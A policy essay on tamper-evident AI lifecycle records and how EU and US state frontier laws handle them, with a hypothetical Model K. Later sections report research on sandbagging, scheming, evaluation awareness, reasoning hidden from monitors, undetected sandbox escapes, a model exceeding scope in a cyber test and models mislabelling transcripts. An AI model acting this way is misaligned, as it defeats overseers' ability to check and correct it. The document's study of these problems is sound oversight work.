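A regulator can check heartbeats and log heads only if developers send them, and none of the main frontier AI laws requires that. Those laws are the EU's AI Act (2024), California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. They require developers to write safety documents, publish some of them and report serious incidents, but none requires hashes, signatures or outside copies for the records behind those documents.

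| Law or code | What developers must record | How long they must keep it | Who may see it | Outside audit | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatic logs of the system's operation | At least six months | National authorities, on request | No audit of logs; outside bodies assess some systems before sale | None specified for logs |
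| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 53, 55, 91 and 92) | Technical documentation, including training and test results; serious incidents for the riskiest models | Ten years for the EU representative of a foreign developer; otherwise no fixed period | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No, but the AI Office may evaluate a model | None specified |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A standard documentation form, evaluation details and key risk decisions | Ten years after the model goes on the market; five years for incident data | The AI Office, on request | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | Documentation must be safe from "unintended alterations" |
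| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Five years for text redacted from published documents | The public, with redactions; a state agency receives incident reports | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus an audit report | The same; the full audit report while a model is in service plus five years | The same; the state also receives the redacted audit report | Yes, every year from 2028 | None |

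Under the five-year rule in the state laws, a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full text, but not the evidence behind it. Model K's developer would have to keep a redacted sentence about the score of 38, but could delete the 200 answers that produced the score. California does vouch for the text of the law itself, with a dated statement at the end of SB 53's official PDF in which the state's Legislative Counsel says that nobody has altered the document since its release.

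### Logs and documentation in the EU

Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. These systems must log events automatically so that providers can identify risks and monitor the systems after sale. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts.

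These logs would contain little about how a developer made a model. If a company built a recruitment tool on Model K, the tool's logs would cover its use of checkpoint B but none of the events from E1 to E6.

The rules for general-purpose models come closer to requiring lifecycle records. Article 53 requires developers to document a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and keep the documentation up to date. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave and documenting those attempts, and must track and report serious incidents.

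Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, including for misleading answers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No state law gives a regulator comparable powers to gather records.

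However, an up-to-date document can be a poor record of the past. After E7, the developer might correctly replace its description of checkpoint A with one of checkpoint B, but an investigator would need both. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply, commits signatories to keeping old versions for ten years. Its safety chapter also calls for records of key decisions about risk, which would include many approvals and waivers.

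The code's clause on "unintended alterations" requires less protection than a tamper-evident log provides. A company could meet it with backups and ordinary access controls and still edit its own records on purpose. The clause is also in the transparency chapter, which xAI did not sign in 2025, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

### Three state laws with one template

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require developers to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028.

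All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose Model K trained for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10,000 × 8.64 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU would presume systemic risk, but none of the state laws would apply. With chips three times as fast, the same run would reach about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, and the state laws would also apply if the developer's revenue was high enough. Training records such as E2 could help a regulator establish which laws cover a model. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider how easily outsiders could verify who falls under them.

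Covered developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial, so Model K's developer would largely decide for itself whether checkpoint B needed a new report.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. Many incidents would not qualify. Suppose E8 records that checkpoint B gave a user detailed help with a biological weapon, but the user was only testing the chatbot and nobody was hurt. The developer would probably not have to report it under any of the three laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment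 report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

None of the three laws expressly lets its agency demand lifecycle records after an incident, although an attorney general could use general investigative powers or seek the records in a lawsuit. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them, while the model was in service and for five years afterward. The 2026 amendment dropped this requirement, but it allows the state's new AI office to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. That might be enough to require regular log heads without a new law.

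Illinois law requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. If the state asked developers to include the weights hash in each summary, an auditor could compare that hash with the ones in E4 and E7.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

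The audit covers only the section of the Act that requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether releasing checkpoint B violated the developer's framework, but would not have to check whether the developer should have reported E8 to the state.

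The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define a financial interest or limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, although Krywko found no such standards for rigorous AI audits.

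Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take away a copy of E4 should at least ask to keep its hash and the latest log head, in case of a later dispute.

The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and examine internal controls. It must also explain the method and the information the auditor reviewed, name the staff involved, disclose conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails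 to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The developer must keep the full report for years, but the Act has no similar rule for the records the auditor examined. By 2033 a regulator could have a report in which the auditor found the developer's controls sound, but not the records needed to check that finding.

The Illinois audit meets only some of the requirements for independent verification listed in Accounting Today. The examiner should come from outside the company and see the underlying records, which the Act largely provides for. Someone other than the company should set the standard, but under the Act the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. A wrong opinion should also have real consequences, but the Act's penalties apply to developers, not to careless auditors.

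Other states are moving to regulate auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed two further laws in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

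### Federal bills and the case for prompt records

Congress had passed none of its main frontier AI proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes its auditors as licensed "Independent Verification Organizations". Under an earlier bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, such organisations would report to a federal agency at least twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends that bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) also covers two Senate proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The draft would place government evaluators inside companies.

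Germer (2026), a certified public accountant, welcomes the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* but argues that oversight "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the event. The point is familiar in accounting, where an invoice written on the day of a sale is better evidence than a manager's recollection at the end of the year.

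The argument applies strongly to yearly AI audits. An auditor who arrived in January could be asking about a release from the previous April. The engineer might have left, and the risk officer would know how the release turned out, which could affect their explanation of why it had seemed safe. A record from April would at least preserve the reasons the officer gave before the outcome was known.

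### A procedure for regulators

No regulator is publicly known to run a procedure based on signed AI lifecycle records, but one could do so with existing tools. Starting well before any incident, each developer would send the regulator a log head every day and another immediately after every deployment, each with a consistency proof. For a log of a million records, a year of daily heads and proofs would take up less than a megabyte.

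The developer would also deposit the hash of its safety framework on the day each new version took effect. All three state laws let a developer publish a changed framework up to 30 days after changing it. Without the hash, a developer could respond to an incident by claiming that it had relaxed the relevant rule the month before.

A duty to preserve records would begin automatically when an incident was opened. It would cover the log, the files it refers to, such as weights, datasets, raw test answers and conversations, and any keys needed to decrypt them. The developer would have to suspend its usual deletion schedule for this material. The duty should also cover near misses. Otherwise, the files behind an incident like E8 might be deleted before anyone outside the company heard of it.

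The regulator would then request particular records, such as every record about one checkpoint, its parents and its descendants. The developer could use a committed index to prove that it had left nothing out. A request for everything about the company's models would expose unrelated secrets and overwhelm the staff who had to read the records. The regulator should also request some evidence from outside the log, such as the scheduler's job numbers.

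Next, the regulator would compare the records with the framework in force on the relevant day. For each promise in the framework, such as "we test every model before release", it would look for the record that should exist if the company had kept the promise. Vague promises would be hard to check this way, because almost any record would be consistent with a promise of "appropriate" testing.

Finally, the law should set out in advance what happens when a record is missing or fails a check. One possible scheme follows.

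| Finding | What the developer must do first | Consequence without a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new log head conflicts with an older one | Preserve both versions and explain within a day | The regulator treats everything after the last consistent head as unverified and orders a full audit |
| A required record is missing | Show other evidence of the step within ten days | The regulator presumes that the step did not happen |
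| A signature fails | Check for a replaced or withdrawn key | The approval or result does not count |
| Someone wrote a record late | Explain the delay | The record counts only from the date it entered the log |
| A file behind a record is missing | Search the backups | The record counts as unsupported, with a higher penalty if staff deleted the file after the duty to preserve began |

The developer needs a chance to explain because software faults can produce most of these findings. US federal courts also treat accidental and deliberate losses of evidence differently. If a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, a judge can order measures to repair the harm, but can presume the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to keep it from the other side. A safety regulator could reasonably be stricter about approvals for release, since a developer can always rerun the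 test.

### Model K after the incident

Suppose this procedure had been in force when checkpoint B gave its harmful answer, and that the user reported the answer to the company and the regulator on 21 April 2026.

| Date | Event | Records under the latest log head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | The developer deploys checkpoint B | 7 |
| 21 April | Staff open the incident, and the regulator sends a preservation notice | 8 |
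| 22 April | The risk officer adds an approval of checkpoint B dated 1 April | 9 |
| 24 April | The regulator requests all records about checkpoint B, its parents and its descendants, and the scheduler's job list | 9 |
| 28 April | The developer publishes a new framework, which it says took effect on 30 March | 9 |
| 1 May | The developer answers the request | 9 |

The approval is the easiest problem to resolve. Its signature is valid, but it is the ninth record in the log, and the log head from 21 April covers only the first eight records. The approval was therefore added after the incident opened. The regulator can treat it as a statement the officer made on 22 April, and ask why it has an earlier date.

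The new framework no longer requires a fresh evaluation after "minor" fine-tuning, so it would allow the release of checkpoint B without one. The developer published the framework 29 days after the claimed change, within the legal limit, but deposited no hash on 30 March. The regulator therefore applies the previous version, which required a test of every checkpoint before release, and the log contains no such test for checkpoint B.

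The job list then shows that job 4104 ran on 27 March and has no recorded outcome. An engineer says in an interview that this was the unlogged test in which checkpoint B scored 71. The storage system would have deleted the raw answers after 30 days, on 26 April, but the preservation notice prevented this, so the regulator can read them instead of relying on the engineer's memory.

The regulator could now order the company to return to checkpoint A until someone had properly evaluated B. Under SB 53 as it stands, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the company's failure to follow its framework. A second penalty might follow if the company had told the public that the deployed model passed its tests. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the backdated approval would make that defence harder to believe.

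### Who should run the log and hold the keys?

The developer should usually run its own log, because it produces the records and must already protect the secrets in them. A government log would be harder for the company to manipulate, but the state would then hold every frontier developer's confidential records, and a fault in its system could halt their work. If the developer runs the log, witnesses provide the protection against manipulation. Regulators in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels should agree on one group of witnesses, or at least compare the heads they receive, so they would notice a split log.

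Regulators should not hold the developer's signing keys. If an agency held them and the risk officer denied approving checkpoint B, the company could suggest that someone at the agency had signed instead. The regulator needs only the public keys and a list of who holds each signing key.

A company could make its stored records unreadable by destroying the decryption keys, or could lose the keys in a bankruptcy. To guard against both, it could split each key into three parts, held by the company, its auditor and an independent custodian, so that any two parts would open the archive. The auditor and custodian could then open it without the company, so the law would have to specify when they may.

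The rules for auditors need the most work. In Illinois, the audit report reaches the state through the developer, with redactions, and the developer can impose confidentiality on the auditor. The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees. An auditor who found that the log had split in two would need a safe way to tell the agency without waiting for the annual report. US securities law has given financial auditors such a channel since 1995. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act tells the company's board, and if the board fails to inform the SEC, the auditor must do so. An AI auditor could follow the same steps and send only the conflicting log heads and the positions of the affected records, which would reveal no trade secrets.

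The burden on smaller developers depends mostly on the audits. Hashing and depositing log heads costs very little, but even the most limited audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but it could be ruinous for a start-up. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also found that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. A sensible compromise would be to require every developer above the computing threshold to deposit log heads, and only the large ones to undergo yearly audits. Small developers would still need staff time to connect their tools to the log, so a regulator should offer free software and a long transition.

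### Objections

Critics of mandatory audits worry that companies will learn to produce the right paperwork without becoming safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Employers had wide discretion over whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. Frontier developers will have similar discretion over what counts as a substantial modification.

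Signed records would not solve this problem, and could make empty compliance look more impressive. But they would let a regulator choose a few releases at random and follow each one from the raw answers to the approval, which is harder for a developer to prepare for than a request for a policy document. The regulator could also set some definitions itself. If any change to the weights required either a new evaluation or a signed reason for skipping it, the developer of Model K would have to provide one or the other, even if it called the fine-tuning minor.

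Security staff may object that a competitor or foreign intelligence service that stole an organised archive would learn which datasets a developer used, which training methods worked and which dangerous tests its models failed. Regulators' systems can be breached too. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had entered its filing system the year before and might have traded on what they found. This is a strong argument against sending whole archives to the government, but a much weaker one against sending log heads, which are useless to a thief. The developer would still have a well-indexed archive on its own machines, so it should encrypt sensitive files separately and limit how many each person can open in a day.

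Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. An engineer who expects a court to read every entry may write "test completed" and discuss the worrying result by phone. A company might also route its evaluations through lawyers to keep the results private. In US law, privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, so this would not necessarily keep a test score secret, but it could delay an investigation by months.

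The present penalties could encourage developers to delete records. Suppose a developer releases a model despite a failing score and expects a $1 million penalty if the record survives. If it deletes the record and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering this, the expected penalty under the same $1 million limit is $200,000. The penalty for deleting the record would have to exceed $5 million for keeping it to cost less. A real company would also consider lawsuits, its reputation and possible criminal charges, but the law should not reward it for deleting evidence.

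Regulators could make people less afraid to record problems by punishing honest mistakes less than missing or false records. US aviation works partly this way. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and deliberate violations are not covered. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who promptly logged the score of 71, while leaving the company responsible for releasing checkpoint B anyway. The company could still face private lawsuits unless legislators limited those too, which would take a remedy away from people the model had harmed.

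## Does an intact record show that a model is safe?

Suppose Model K's developer had made none of its mistakes. It does not fine-tune checkpoint A further, so the tested, approved and deployed weights all have the hash 7c1e…. The log is complete, and hardware attestation confirms that the servers run checkpoint A in the approved configuration. The developer announces that Model K gives a novice no material help with a biological weapon, citing the 38 of 200 test tasks it solved, which is below the company's limit of 60.

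An auditor could confirm every fact in this announcement without learning whether the safety claim is true. Inferring the safety claim from the score takes six steps, and the records help much more with some steps than with others.

| What has to be true | Effect of signed records | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tested the right weights | Settle it | Matching hashes, backed by attestation |
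| The developer reported every run | Settle it, if the log is complete | A full list of runs to compare with the published results |
| The test measures the danger | Help a little | The tasks and raw answers, for experts to examine |
| The model showed its full ability | Help | The prompts, tools, attempts and time that the evaluator used |
| The result holds in real use | Help | The live configuration, incidents and flagged conversations |
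| The limit of 60 is right | Do nothing | Only who chose the limit, when, and for what stated reason |

The first point is important because versions of the same model can behave differently. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the one Anthropic released. When the models had no particular goal, the released version schemed half as often as the early one. When the instructions pushed them strongly towards a goal, there was no significant difference. A result reported only for "Opus 4" could therefore be badly wrong for one of the two versions.

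But the other steps limit how much good records can raise confidence. Suppose an auditor without signed records thinks each of the six steps has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Perfect records would raise the chance for each of the first two steps to almost 100%, and the combined chance to about 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the auditor then learns that the test has only a 50% chance of measuring the danger, the combined chance falls to 0.5 × 0.9³, or 36%. These are the chances that the safety argument holds, and Model K might be harmless even if the argument fails.

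### Does the test measure the danger?

"Material help" means how much more a novice can do with the model than the same novice could do without it. E4 measures how many tasks the model solves by itself, so its score could be misleading in either direction. A model might know a lot but explain it badly, or it might fail most of the tasks and still get a novice past the one problem they could not solve alone.

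Written tests and laboratory work can give very different impressions of what AI models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of those who could use AI models completed the whole series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet.

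That is roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models are now more than a year old. Anthropic has seen more worrying results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company had strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". (Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model.)

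A total score also doesn't show which tasks the model solved. If its 38 correct answers include every question about the stage where novices usually fail, it could be more dangerous than a model whose 60 correct answers are all textbook facts. E4 contains the hash of the results file, so a biologist could check years later that the answers are unchanged and sort them by stage, but would still have to know which stage matters.

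Training can also make a test's results unreliable. Cotra notes that companies report alignment benchmark results, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. An auditor could use the dataset records to search for questions that closely resemble those in the test. Any close matches would be a reason to distrust a good score, but the test could still be a poor one even if the auditor found none.

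Sometimes a test produces no usable result, and signing the record of every run would not supply one. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR tried but was unable to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself.

### Did the model show its full ability?

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in an evaluation, for example by trying different prompts, giving it tools, allowing it more time, or fine-tuning it on similar problems. If evaluators do this poorly, a capable model can get the same low score as a model that lacks the capability.

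The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, one try will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A patient user could make 20 tries, although a novice might not recognise the right answer among them. AISI also found, according to techUK, that agents that could search or run code were becoming more useful for parts of biological design. If Model K's evaluator gave it no tools, its score of 38 applies only to the model without them.

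Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Turning off the safety filters does not undo a model's training to decline dangerous requests. Suppose Model K declined 80 of the 200 tasks and the test software counted those as failures. Its 38 successes then came from 120 attempts, a rate of 32%. At that rate, it would have solved about 63 of all 200 tasks, which is over the company's limit. This estimate is rough because the refused tasks may have been harder, but it would justify repeating the test on a version trained not to refuse.

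Good evaluation records should include the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the raw answers. An auditor could tell from them how hard the evaluator tried, but not what a better evaluator would have achieved. Finding that out requires letting someone else test the model.

The model itself may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is one form of scheming, which Apollo Research defines as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals". In Apollo's view, a sufficiently capable scheming model would pass its evaluations and behave well whenever someone was watching. A complete record of perfect behaviour under test would therefore be weak evidence that such a model is safe.

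### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test without having a hidden plan. It may have learned during training that certain kinds of question come from evaluators and that caution scores better. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

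A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, just as a careful person might wonder about a strange request and then answer it normally. But the figure makes good behaviour harder to interpret, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Even with full transcripts, it can be hard to tell whether a model is safe, as a dispute over an AISI security test shows. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when the researchers tested them.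 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

Both organisations could have identical, authentic transcripts and still disagree, because both explanations predict the same good behaviour. Researchers could help separate the explanations by giving a model several versions of the same task, some with obvious signs of a test and others copied closely from ordinary work, and seeing whether its conduct changes. AISI tried something similar when it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. So the older model's behaviour was probably not just a result of thinking that nobody could get hurt.

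Model K's auditor could compare E4 with real conversations in the same way. If users' questions about biology got fuller answers than similar questions in the test, the score of 38 would be too low. Signed request logs would make the comparison more trustworthy, though privacy rules might prevent the auditor from reading many of them.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Much of the hope for catching a model that holds back depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's chain of thought and actions. If models can do difficult reasoning without writing it down, even a fully authentic transcript is less useful.

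In December 2026 AISI reported that newer models could do more reasoning without writing it down. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong student competitor. According to 凤凰网科技, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

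A third experiment tested monitors that see only actions. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

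These results don't show that models secretly plot during ordinary work. Solving an equation silently is different from silently planning a deception, and the models hid things because researchers asked them to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning. But the trend is worrying. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a May report for which the institute interviewed 25 experts, concluded that the foundations of present oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties they tracked had weakened faster than they expected.

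For Model K, the results file behind E4 might contain a wrong answer with a few plausible lines of working. The auditor could establish that the model produced exactly this text, but the text may give no indication of whether the model knew the right answer and withheld it.

Labels can mislead too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. If such a model mislabelled Model K's test answers as "harmful" or "harmless", an intact log would still contain the false labels. An auditor should therefore be able to trace any label back to the original text and relabel a sample by hand.

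If the exact weights and the full text of a session are saved, researchers can investigate further by rerunning the model on that text. This recreates its activations, the internal values it calculates, apart from small rounding differences. Present methods for interpreting activations are limited, but researchers in 2030 may have better ones, and they will need checkpoint A itself, not just its hash.

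### Real use and the choice of a limit

Even a good test covers a small part of what users do. E4 is stricter than normal use because it runs without filters, but users might do things it doesn't cover, such as spending three weeks on one problem or combining Model K's answers with those of a second model.

The developer's filters provide extra protection, but not complete protection. AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its experts needed to find a general way round them rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours may deter a casual user, but it is not long for someone seriously trying to build a weapon.

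Records made after release can reveal problems that the test missed, such as a rise in flagged conversations or an incident like E8, but they are much less useful for proving that there are no such problems. A filter that misses a dangerous answer usually leaves no flag, and a novice who got useful help would have no reason to report it.

The limit of 60, by contrast, depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the model doubles that chance, it adds an expected 0.001 attacks a year. A novice who uses the model is still almost certain to fail, so the developer might call the help immaterial. But if a successful attack would kill a million people, the model causes an expected 1,000 more deaths a year. Two honest people could accept all these numbers and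 still disagree about releasing the model. They would also struggle to say what score out of 200 corresponds to a doubling.

Evaluators also find it difficult to judge whether a model is safe. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and later wrote that it was still unsure whether this advice had been adequate or overly cautious. Companies also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research in the same report that assessed its models' risks. Such changes can be reasonable, since early thresholds were partly guesses. Dated records would show when a company changed a threshold, but not whether the old or the new one was correct.

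### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk

Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is harder to rule out than the danger of novices with weapons, which people can describe and try to test. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The assessment covered its models as of 15 July, including one that it used only internally.

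The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without detection. Several of the other claims depend on this one. For instance, Anthropic argues that it has seen no severe hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed such misalignment.

Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would usually have to misbehave several times before it caused a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts and a model makes ten independent ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a model that has found a method the monitor can't detect may use it all ten times. The attempts are then not independent, and the chance of catching any of them could be close to zero.

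Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

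METR agreed with Anthropic, but safety that depends on a model's limited abilities may not carry over to the next model, whereas good safeguards might. By December, Anthropic had released newer models than those in the report. A signed copy of the July assessment would still pass every check, even though the assessment could be out of date.

METR made small changes to the review after Anthropic's comments, without altering its conclusions. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, without the underlying transcripts, so they had to rely on the company's account of what its monitors had caught and missed.

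Signed records would have let them check some of that account. They could have measured the share of internal AI use that the monitors covered, counted the alerts that staff had investigated, and repeated the monitoring tests on examples they chose themselves. The claim about covert capabilities would still have been the hardest to assess, because the most important evidence would be of behaviour that nobody had recorded. More access doesn't always produce a firmer conclusion. METR had other non-public material when it assessed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

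### Four claims about subversion

A developer would have to defend four claims, each with different records, to rule out the kinds of subversion that Apollo Research set out to study at OpenAI.

| Claim | Records an auditor would need | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not undermine its own alignment | Checkpoints from throughout training, training transcripts, rewards and fine-tuning data | Whether it gave the rewarded answers while keeping a different aim |
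| The model did not undermine its own controls | Every change to its monitors, filters and permissions, and who or what made it | Whether a harmful change was sabotage or a mistake |
| The model did not undermine its successors' alignment | All the data, labels and reward code that it produced for later models | Whether a slight bias in the data would change a later model's aims |
| The model did not undermine its successors' controls | The code and tests that it wrote for later monitors, with the human reviews | Whether the code has a flaw that every reviewer missed |

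Most of these records come from training, which an evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine. Apollo Research therefore proposes "training-run assessments", in which outside groups would examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The developer's responses may be the most revealing. Suppose a checkpoint lied to its testers in week three, and staff trained it further until the lying stopped. The final model would pass the test. Without a record of week three, an auditor wouldn't know to ask whether the further training had removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it.

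Records could help researchers test the third claim. Suppose Model K wrote 40,000 of the million examples the company used to train a successor, Model L. If the records identify those examples, researchers can train one smaller model with them and another without them, then compare how the two behave. They can't run this experiment if nobody tracked which examples came from Model K. The data might affect a smaller model differently than it affects Model L, so a negative result would be only partly reassuring.

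Records are most useful for the second claim, because a change to a monitor is a definite event with a time and an author, and least useful for the first, which concerns the model's goals. For all four claims, a clean record could mean either that there was no subversion or that the model was capable enough to keep it out of the record.

### Could verified logs make weak arguments look stronger?

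Some critics fear that verification will give companies credit they have not earned. Cotra considers the science too young for verification, and Gyges (2026) is harsher about embedded evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, so presenting it as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

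The same concern applies to signed logs, although neither critic is writing about them. A press release could say "independently verified", and few readers would ask which of the six steps the auditor had verified. A company could also choose to make claims that are easy to verify. Model K's developer might prove that it ran all 200 tasks on the right weights, which would draw attention away from whether they were the right tasks. Regulators could make the same mistake, since counting valid signatures is much easier than judging a biology test.

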